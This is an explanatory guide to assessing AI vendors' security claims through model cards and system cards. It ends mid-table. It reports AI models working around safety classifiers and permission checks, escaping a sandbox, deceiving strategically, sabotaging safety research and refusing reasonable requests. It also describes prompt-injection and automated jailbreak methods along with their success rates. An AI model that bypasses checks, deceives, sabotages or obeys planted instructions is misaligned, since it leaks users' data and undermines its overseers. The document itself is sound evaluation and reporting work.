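# How to assess an AI vendor's claim that a new model is its most secure so far

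## Safety documents for AI models and the claims made in them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though the term has no agreed technical boundary. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, uses it on its *Frontier safety* page for its own "most powerful foundation models", meaning large models that serve as the base for many products. Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) all publish safety documents for such models, and these often compare a new model favourably with older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 "our most robust model to date" on one outside benchmark of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Robustness here means how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone tries to make it fail.

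A buyer judging a claim such as "our most secure model yet" needs to know what kind of document supports it and which kind of security the vendor tested.

### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model, its intended uses, its limits and its test results. Google uses model cards for its whole Gemini family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives their purpose as providing "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance.

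A system card is a longer document of the same kind, which also covers the protections around the model, the evaluations of dangerous capabilities and the decision to release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises in the whole system, from training data to finished product, so a description of the model alone will miss much of that risk. The paper compares the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without wheels and steering.

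Some companies also write a separate risk report on how much harm their models could do and what the company does to prevent it. Anthropic publishes a system card with every release but a risk report only periodically, covering all its models at once. Its August 2026 report is 186 pages long and describes the position as of 15 July that year, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). In each later system card, Anthropic explains whether the new model changes that assessment. Google instead writes reports on individual models, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is more than 90 pages long, and summarises the results in the model card.

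The label on a safety document doesn't reliably indicate what it contains. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a "model card" in the second paragraph. "Safety documentation" is a better term for everything a vendor publishes about the safety of a release, including notes on method and later corrections.

Staff from several of the vendor's departments write its safety documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes engineers who care most about performance, safety teams who care about risk and communications teams who manage the public message, often with no shared process. Regulators read the documents for evidence that a company governs its models properly. Researchers want methods and numbers they can compare. Hospitals, schools and public agencies that buy AI products depend on the documents to learn about a model's risks and what changed between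 versions.

### Attacks, safeguards and tests

These documents often discuss two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for something dangerous as research for a novel. In an indirect prompt injection, someone attacks the user by hiding instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or email, to change what the model does. For example, an employee might ask an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of which tells the assistant to send the others to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it leaks the employee's email.

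Safeguards are protections that a vendor adds around the model. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) might block questions about making pathogens, and another check might hold a payment until a person approves it. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends several layers of defense against indirect prompt injection, including training the model to resist it, checking the model's inputs and outputs, and restricting the system around the model. It also acknowledges that "no model is completely immune" and describes the goal as making attacks harder and more expensive.

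A vendor can sell one model as several products with different safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields must apply for Mythos. A jailbreak result for Fable is therefore no evidence about Mythos until someone checks which safeguards were switched on.

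A surface is the setting in which people use and attack a model, such as chat, a coding tool, a browser or an email agent. The same model can be safe enough on one surface and exposed on another. For example, a web page with hidden malicious instructions threatens an agent that browses the web, but not a chat window with no web access. Anthropic therefore gives separate prompt injection results for coding, computer use and browser use.

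Red teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make a model fail. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding serious jailbreaks. Hundreds of people have taken part, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In October 2026, the company announced that, for chemical and biological weapons, it had met its goal of building an in-house method that finds at least as much as all of those participants combined.

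Testers usually report the results of such work as an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of scenarios attacked, in which the attacker gets the intended result. If red teamers send an email assistant 200 messages with hidden instructions and it obeys 6 of them, the rate is 3%. Even that rate may be enough for an attacker who can send messages for free.

### Four meanings of "secure"

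Vendors and their readers use "secure" for at least four different properties, and a model can gain on one while it loses on another.

Anthropic's "most robust" sentence concerned resistance to manipulation: the model goes on doing what its user asked even when a third party plants instructions in its path. Refusal to help attackers is a separate matter. Here the user is the one with bad intentions, asking outright for ransomware, say, and the question is whether the model declines. (A jailbreak tests both properties, since the attacker manipulates the model in order to get the help.)

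Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt injection evaluation. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards of the released product, so customers may see more refusals than the figures suggest. Even so, depending on which results they quote, someone could call Opus 5.5 either at least as secure as Opus 5 or the least secure model in the comparison.

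"Secure" can also mean that a model stays within its permissions when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 100 of every million monitored outputs (0.01%). Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. An outside testing partner also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. For a company about to give an agent full access to its file servers, this kind of security may matter more than refusals do.

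The last meaning of "secure" concerns theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the vendor's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the security of model weights. The company's security staff are responsible for protecting the weights, and a model's scores on prompt injection or refusal tests don't measure how well they do it.

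### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards as records of one to two pages, much shorter than they later became. Most of the nine authors worked at Google. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so people usually date it to that year.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" is mainly about fairness rather than attacks. It cites commercial face recognition systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a fault that came to light only after people were using the products. It therefore recommends that developers break test results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and race. Its template for a model card also covers intended uses, metrics, test data, training data, ethical considerations and caveats, with a heading for "out-of-scope" uses inspired by the warning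 labels on food and toys. The paper includes example cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. The cards are intended for policymakers, organisations considering adoption and people affected by a model, as well as engineers. The paper accepts that companies will withhold some information, and states that a card is not "a requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques".

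Safety documents have grown because a frontier model does much more than a smile detector. It can write software, operate a browser and answer questions about virology. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long, with chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and the model's own welfare. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was even longer, at 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose author admits skipping parts of the card.

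In the spring of 2025, the argument was over whether companies would publish safety documents at all. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies had pledged to report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including their safety evaluations and adversarial test results. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In late March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, advertised as its most capable model, without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on 9 April that a Google spokesperson had called the documents "forthcoming" a week before and that none had appeared since.

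Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". It lacked key results, such as those from red-team tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. Bankston suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release or was withholding the results until the model lost its "preview" label, although the public could already use it. Google called the charge that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". It said that it had tested the model before release and that a fuller report, published once per model family, would follow with the final version.

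OpenAI's dispute, in the same month, depended on what counts as a frontier model. The company published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. In both disputes, the vendor decided which releases called for a full report, and when.

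The largest companies now publish cards routinely. OpenAI released the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Park reported for the trade site Forkast that OpenAI rated Astra in the card as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is a public index with entries from Gemini 1.0 to the models of autumn 2026, almost all of them dated.

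The date on the entry for Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026, is that of an update, and the index doesn't record what Google changed. Anthropic added a changelog to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication. It had removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it had wrongly credited to the new one, and had corrected its account of an outside group's findings. Anyone relying on a figure from a card should save the copy it came from.

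### The vendor as builder, tester and author

For all these documents, the vendor builds the model, chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the summary. Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. At each step, a company can favour its own product without writing anything false. For example, it can choose tests on which the model does well, or open the summary with the only comparison that had a good result.

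*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviews the card for the previous pair of models. Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks and that it blocked prompt injection less well, but had put this inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. The reviewers considered this the clearest case of the model looking better in the card than the evidence warranted. They also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depended on Anthropic's internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They saw similar limitations in the cards from OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with saying more than either about how its models compare with rivals.

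Outside testers help, though often on the vendor's terms. The evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, but Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) confirm in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing.

There is still a good case for the vendor doing most of the testing. Nobody else has comparable access. Anthropic can test successive versions of a model during training, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and it can monitor what the model does inside the company. An outsider with only the public product could hardly have found the cases where Mythos 5.1 got around permission checks. The vendor also has the computers and staff to run far more tests than a university group or a customer could. And vendors do publish results that embarrass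 them. In its summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reported both the sandbox incident and that the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

Some secrecy is reasonable too. A full account of the jailbreaks that worked would help future attackers, and Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed disclosure can reveal a company's training methods and data sources to rivals. The commitments that Google signed in Seoul let a company withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk" or would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. But the company decides when those exceptions apply, and readers can seldom tell whether a gap in a card is hiding a dangerous detail or a bad result.

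## Turning the statement into claims that can be checked

An assessment starts with the vendor's claims, because a gap in a safety document matters only if one of them depends on what is missing. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google's November 2025 announcement of the model, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called it "our most secure model yet" and wrote that it had undergone "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" of any Google model. They named three improvements: less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), more resistance to prompt injections and better protection against misuse for cyberattacks. They referred readers to the model card for details.

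The short passage contains at least five claims, and evidence for one does not support the others. For example, a lower rate of flattery does not show that the model can be trusted with access to a mailbox.

### The parts of a checkable claim

A reader can check a claim once they know what the vendor tested, for which property, against which baseline (the earlier or rival model used for comparison), under what conditions, and how large the difference was.

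The claim of "increased resistance to prompt injections" is unclear in five respects. The object could be the bare model, which a software company reaches through Google's programming interface, or the Gemini app with Google's safeguards around it. The property could be resistance to instructions hidden in emails, in web pages or in calendar entries. The baseline is presumably Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the card uses it, but the announcement doesn't name a model. The conditions include who wrote the attacks, how many tries the attackers had and which tools the model could use. The size of the increase is also unclear, because a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 59% and a fall to 1% would both count as increased resistance.

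A full version of the claim, with invented figures, might read: "In a simulated email assistant without product safeguards, the new model leaked private data in 12% of 500 conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor, when attackers could revise their messages." A company planning an email assistant could use a claim this specific. If the vendor hasn't supplied one of the five parts, it is better to write "not stated" than to guess, because the buyer should ask the vendor about each missing part before signing.

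In "our most secure model yet", the word "our" limits the comparison to Google's own models, and OpenAI's similar wording for GPT-6 Astra does the same. If 95% of attacks succeeded against a company's last model and 90% succeed against its new one, the new model is the company's most secure but may still be the least secure on the market.

Critics sometimes miss as well that such a claim compares a model only with the vendor's own earlier models. In *Gemini 3*, the newsletter writer Zvi contrasted Google's phrase with a comparison by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who found Gemini worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on a group of measures including jailbreaks, bioweapons assistance and deception. That finding is a good reason for a buyer to look at the rivals, but it doesn't refute Google's claim, which didn't cover them.

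"Most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" has a different weakness. It describes how much testing Google did, and more testing doesn't make a model more secure if it only finds more faults. Google did widen some of its testing for Gemini 3. Its human red teamers covered more potential issues than they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to severe harm, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a new set of 13 simulated cyberattacks and an experiment with 610 people on whether the model could manipulate their beliefs. Google also retired several older cyber tests that it thought added little. Neither document lists the tests for each Google model side by side, so a reader can't confirm that this set was the largest.

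Some of the extra testing also found problems. Outside evaluators found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances, and that it was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research. Google DeepMind's own tests found that the model used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not more effectively. The company judged severe harm from the deception very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding detection. These findings are compatible with "most comprehensive", which describes the scope of the testing, so a buyer would be wrong to read the phrase as a good result.

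### What Google published about Gemini 3

The model card compares Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro on five automated tests. The changes are −10.4% for text safety, +0.2% for multilingual safety, +3.1% for image-to-text safety (written answers to prompts containing images), +7.9% for tone and +3.7% for unjustified refusals. Google DeepMind describes these as increases or decreases "in performance", which would make −10.4% look like a serious decline.

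A negative number on the Gemini 3 card's safety tests is almost certainly an improvement. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation, Google explains that a downward arrow on its safety tests means fewer violations of its content policies. The Gemini 3 card marks improvements in green and regressions in red, but the colours vanish when someone pastes the table into an email, so it is best to check the original PDF. According to a footnote, a positive number is an improvement for tone, which suggests that the other measures run the opposite way. Google also uses the label "non-egregious" for losses that its staff reviewed and found minor, and the label appears only beside three positive numbers, +0.2%, +3.1% and +3.7%.

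Later cards follow the same pattern. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), the only change with the label is a rise of 0.1% in multilingual safety, while a drop of 10.4% in unjustified refusals is unlabelled. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) applies the label to two small rises and no falls. So Gemini 3 Pro improved on text safety and tone, got slightly worse on multilingual safety and somewhat worse on images, and refused more reasonable requests. Zvi read the refusals figure the same way and called it disappointing. For a later model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* reports "a slight regression in unjustified refusals" in words, so readers don't have to infer it.

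Google summarizes the Gemini 3 results by saying the model outperforms its predecessor "across both safety and tone". That is fair if text matters most, as it does for many users, but the model did worse than its predecessor on two of the three safety tests.

The size of the main gain is also hard to judge, because the card gives changes without starting rates. Google calls the changes "absolute" percentages, which should mean percentage points. If Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policies in 20% of the text tests, a fall of 10.4 points would roughly halve the rate, to 9.6%. If it broke them in 60%, the new model would still break them in about half. A reader can infer only that the old rate was at least 10.4%. Earlier cards can't supply the starting rate, because Google has since revised the tests and warns that the new results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

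Google's staff reviewed flagged answers and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. They may well be right, but the card doesn't describe a similar review of the gains. If the automated grader made enough mistakes to account for the losses, it may have made some in the gains too.

These tests are only loosely related to security. They measure whether the model produces content that Google forbids, such as hate speech or dangerous medical advice, not whether it resists manipulation. Google comes closest to addressing security in the card's list of main risks, where it describes jailbreak vulnerability as "improved compared to Gemini 2.5 Pro but still an open research problem". It gives no success rate to support the claimed improvement.

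**Sycophancy.** The card and the framework report contain no measure of sycophancy. The tone test covers how objective the model sounds when it refuses a request, whereas a sycophancy test would check, for example, whether the model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. After trying the model, Zvi thought it was still prone to flattery and to giving users what they would approve of. This is weak evidence because it is one person's experience, but there is no published figure to compare it with.

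**Prompt injection.** Google describes its defences but not how well they work. The framework report lists several layers, including classifiers that look for malicious instructions, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, one layer stops Gemini from displaying images from outside addresses, which an attacker could use to steal data. These protections are sensible, but they are largely part of the product, not the model, so a company that builds an email agent on the model alone may have to supply its own. Google also published this list in June 2025, five months before Gemini 3 came out, so the list alone can't show that the new model resists prompt injection better than the old one.

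A success rate for prompt injections would settle the question, but neither document gives one. The February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro repeats the same five tests and also omits the rate. Concern about helping attackers is a poor explanation for the omission, since a percentage is of very little use to an attacker and Google had published such percentages for Gemini 2.5. Google also still considered the problem ongoing. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote for Google's security team that this was not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

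**Misuse for cyberattacks.** The framework report has much more on this subject, but most of it concerns how well the model can attack rather than how well Google prevents people from using it to attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, though Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved them without the shortcuts. It completed none of the 13 newer challenges, which simulate attacks from start to finish.

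Google therefore placed Gemini 3 Pro above its alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early warning level that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached, but below the "critical capability level" at which the company would expect severe harm without further safeguards. Google cautions that the two models were tested under different conditions, since Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools, including web search, and was allowed to work for longer.

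Google reports that it filters requests, trains the model to refuse concrete help with attacks, and has red teams test these safeguards. It says the safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed" but does not report the red teams' results, an omission Zvi harshly criticized.

A more capable model can also offset the gain from better safeguards. Suppose the old safeguards stopped 80% of malicious requests for hacking help and the new ones stop 90% (both figures are invented). With the old model, 20% of requests got through and the model could complete about half of the tasks, so about 10% of requests ended in a working attack. With the new model, 10% get through and the model can complete 11 in 12 tasks, so about 9% of requests end in a working attack. The vendor could truthfully announce that it had halved the share of malicious requests getting past its safeguards, even though the public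 would be hardly any safer.

### The earlier claim, which had a paper behind it

Google had already made almost the same claim about Gemini 2.5 in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called it "our most secure model family to date", but tied the phrase to one property, protection against indirect prompt injection during tool use. A white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), accompanied the claim, and the Gemini 2.5 technical report describes the tests and their results.

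The main test involves an assistant that can read and send email. A user has told it something private, such as a passport number. An attacker, who can't see that conversation, sends the user an email with hidden instructions to forward the secret to an outside address. The user then asks the assistant to summarise the email. The attack succeeds if the model sends the secret instead of only summarising the email. The conversations and passport numbers are synthetic.

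Google automated the writing of the malicious emails, because people are slow at it. The technical report describes three methods:

- In Actor Critic, a second AI model proposes an instruction, receives a score for how likely it is to work on Gemini and rewrites it until it does.
- Beam Search begins with a blunt request and adds random fragments of text, keeping those that raise the chance of success.
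- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also searches for persuasive wording, often by means of role-play, but sees only Gemini's written replies. That makes it closer to what an ordinary outsider could do.

All three attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker revises each attempt based on how the target responds. Google then tried the resulting instructions on 500 held-out conversations and reported the best instruction's success rate. The Gemini 1.5 figures in the table below are calculated from the changes that *Gemini 2.5* lists.

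| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

TAP was the most effective attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its success rate fell from 98.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the newer model still revealed the secret in 268 of 500 conversations.

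"Most secure" and "fails more than half the time" are both true here, because "most secure" only compares the 2.5 models with older ones. Every failure rate for the 2.5 models is lower than the rate for the older models of the same size, which is all the claim requires. A typical malicious email would succeed less often than these rates suggest, because Google reported results for the best instruction that an automated attacker found after many revisions. However, an attacker who has found a good instruction can send it to everyone.

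The size of the gain depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash had done worse against TAP than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Google's explanation was that a more capable model is also better at following an attacker's story. The 2.5 version therefore improved by about 45 points over 2.0 but by less than 29 over 1.5.

Google attributes the improvement mainly to what it calls model hardening. Its automated attackers generated many effective malicious instructions, which Google used to train Gemini to ignore such instructions and carry out the user's original request. The researchers also tried defences outside the model, such as using classifiers, rephrasing the incoming text and having the model review its own answer. Several did well on static tests, which use a fixed set of prewritten attacks, but much worse once the attacker could adapt. Google DeepMind concluded that defences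 tested only on static attacks give "a false sense of security".

The results also depend on which model in the family a customer uses. Google acknowledges in the technical report that Gemini 2.5 Pro is less resilient than the less capable Flash. Beam Search attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time against Pro and 4.2% against Flash, though Pro did better than Flash against TAP. A buyer of Pro should use the Pro figures, and should expect a finished product with filters and confirmation steps to do better than either model alone.

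The test design has other limits. The main test covers only attempts to steal private information by email, so it can't show whether the model would delete files or make a purchase on an attacker's orders. Google also used automated attacks to train the model and to test it. The test conversations were new, but the results may overstate the model's security if human attackers use methods that the automated attacks don't include.

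Even so, the Gemini 2.5 claim is much better supported than the Gemini 3 claim. Its object, property, baseline, conditions and size are all on record, and a buyer can draw practical conclusions from them, for example that an email assistant should ask before it sends anything. The Gemini 3 claim is broader and may be just as true. Google had a suitable test but published no result from it in the newer model's card or framework report.

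### Sorting the Gemini 3 statement

The announcement also mentions in-house testing under the Frontier Safety Framework, early access for the UK government's AI Security Institute, and independent assessments by firms including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. With those included, the statement contains these separate claims. "Not shown" means that the card and the framework report don't contain the evidence, though the claim may still be true.

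| Part of the statement | Evidence in the card and framework report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In-house tests in the framework's critical domains | Methods and results for each domain, some of them only in words | Supported |
| Independent assessments by outside experts | Summaries of outside tests on a similar earlier version of the model; the testers' names are missing | Partly supported |
| "Most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" | Wider red teaming and some new tests; no list that allows a comparison with earlier models | Partly supported |
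| "Our most secure model yet" | Better text safety, slightly worse results in two other safety tests, and a statement without figures that jailbreak resistance improved | Not shown |
| Reduced sycophancy | No measure | Not shown |
| Increased resistance to prompt injections | A list of defences; no success rate for either generation | Not shown |
| Improved protection against misuse for cyberattacks | A description of safeguards without test results; hard hacking challenges solved rose from 6 to 11 of 12 | Not shown |

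## What the documentation should contain, and how often it does

Four of the seven claims in Google's Gemini 3 statement have no supporting evidence in the card or the framework report. A buyer can find gaps like these quickly with a list of what a safety document should contain. Researchers have published several standards that help in writing such a list.

### Three reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting a stated minimum and nothing otherwise. The criteria are specific, to discourage vague answers. For example, a company should report the qualifications of the people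 who wrote the marking scheme and whether anyone checked their work, as well as how it developed the test. Information counts only if it appears in the document itself, but a company that withholds dangerous details can still earn the points by giving them to an independent body that vouches for them publicly. McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend the standard to cybersecurity fairly easily.

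STREAM mostly covers the test itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the circumstances of the testing: who the testers were, how the vendor chose and paid them, what access and time they had, and who reviewed their work. It also recommends that testers justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The circumstances matter because a firm that gets most of its income from the vendor has a reason to go easy on it, however good the firm's methods are.

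To help readers compare results from different sources, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, rather than another form for companies to fill in. For each result, the database shows whether the published settings are enough to rerun the test, how well documented the test is, who reported the score and whether other reports of the same score agree. It also identifies the exact version of the test and the scoring rule behind each score, since two companies may use the same name for different tests.

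All three standards concern reporting, not safety. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, as long as an outsider can see the flaws.

### The checklist

The list below combines the three standards. It also includes regressions, which matter to a customer who is replacing an older model.

| Item | What to look for |
|---|---|
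| Version and settings | The exact model tested, whether it is the one on sale, and settings such as reasoning effort |
| Threat | Who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do |
| Test | Number of items, format, source and at least one example |
| Effort | The tools, prompts, time and tries that testers used |
| Safeguards | Which were on and which were off |
| Grader | Who or what marked the results, and how often a check found mistakes |
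| Baseline | Results for human experts or an earlier model under the same conditions |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and a margin of error |
| Regressions | Every measure on which the new model did worse |
| Threshold | The result that would have changed the decision, fixed before the test |
| Reasoning | The steps from the results to the decision to release |
| Outside testers | Names, access, time, payment and right to publish |
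| Known limits | What the test can't show |
| Corrections | Dated changes, with the old and new figures |

Companies test many versions of a model during development, and the one they sell may behave differently. Results can also depend on the settings used. OpenAI has published two rates for how often its older model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy planted in a hacking test. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48.2%, while the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. A general note in the launch post says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so a reader can't tell which setting produced the lower figure.

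A description of the threat lets buyers see whether the vendor tested the kind of attacker they worry about. STREAM's example text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A security report might describe an outsider who can email the user but can't see the model's replies. A bank worried about attacks by its own employees would know the test didn't cover them.

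The fewer questions a test has, the more its score can vary by chance. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model answered 20 of 33 correctly, it would score 61%, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) would run from 44% to 75%. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) also found it unclear whether these questions tested factual recall or planning. A sample question, with any dangerous parts blacked out, would have helped clarify this.

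The format of the questions can hide a real change. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer from several, so a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

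Testers also have to try hard. Zach Stein-Perlman collected examples of weak effort in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its own score on a test of AI research ability from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Weak effort favours the vendor because it makes a model look less dangerous in tests of dangerous abilities and more secure in tests of robustness.

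Tests with safeguards on show what customers will encounter, and tests with them off show what remains if someone bypasses them. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it tested jailbreaks without its production classifiers. Refusals complicate tests of dangerous abilities because a model that declines to answer scores low even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities but makes a new model that refuses more often seem more capable. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of the card, suggests that this explains the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores.

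Many vendors grade answers with a language model, which tends to favour models from its own family. In STREAM's example text, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their marks correlate with the automatic ones at about 0.8, so a reader can judge how far to trust the automatic marks on the other 1,728.

Without a baseline, a score may mean very little. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests, which showed that it was the best of them. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, which is far more worrying than a modest gain over its predecessor. (For one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

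A good average can hide regressions, as the Gemini 3 card showed. Small regressions may be noise. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing hateful requests that included images, but OpenAI calls the difference "not statistically significant". A reader needs the number of test items to check that.

A vendor should set the threshold for an acceptable score before the test, since afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever score it got. It should also state the test's limits, as OpenAI does for its decoy test. Astra never attacked the decoys, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show the model would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test used only two planted targets in unusually hard hacking tasks.

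### Extra questions for performance tests

Safety documents and launch posts also include performance tests, which raise further questions about contamination, tools, tries and cost.

Contamination means that a model saw the test material, or something close to it, during training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might include accounts of those flaws, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder. Even so, 39.0% is probably the better guide to how Astra would do on newly discovered flaws.

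Tools can change a result just as much. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, with a particularly powerful harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). It scored 63% with the test's standard harness. Both figures came from the organisation that runs the test. A customer should ask which setup is closer to the product being sold.

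The number of attempts matters in a similar way. On a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure suits a team that can check several answers and keep the best, but a company that plans to let the model work unattended should use the lower one.

Documentation should report cost alongside the score because a model can often do better by working for longer. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. Long answers can also inflate scores. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 drops by about 3.5 points to 64.7.

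### One test, reported twice

In this invented example, a vendor sells an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. The vendor tests whether hidden instructions in an invoice can redirect the money. A thin report might consist of one sentence: "Our new model blocked more than 90% of malicious instructions in documents, a major improvement on its predecessor."

| Item | Thin report | Adequate report |
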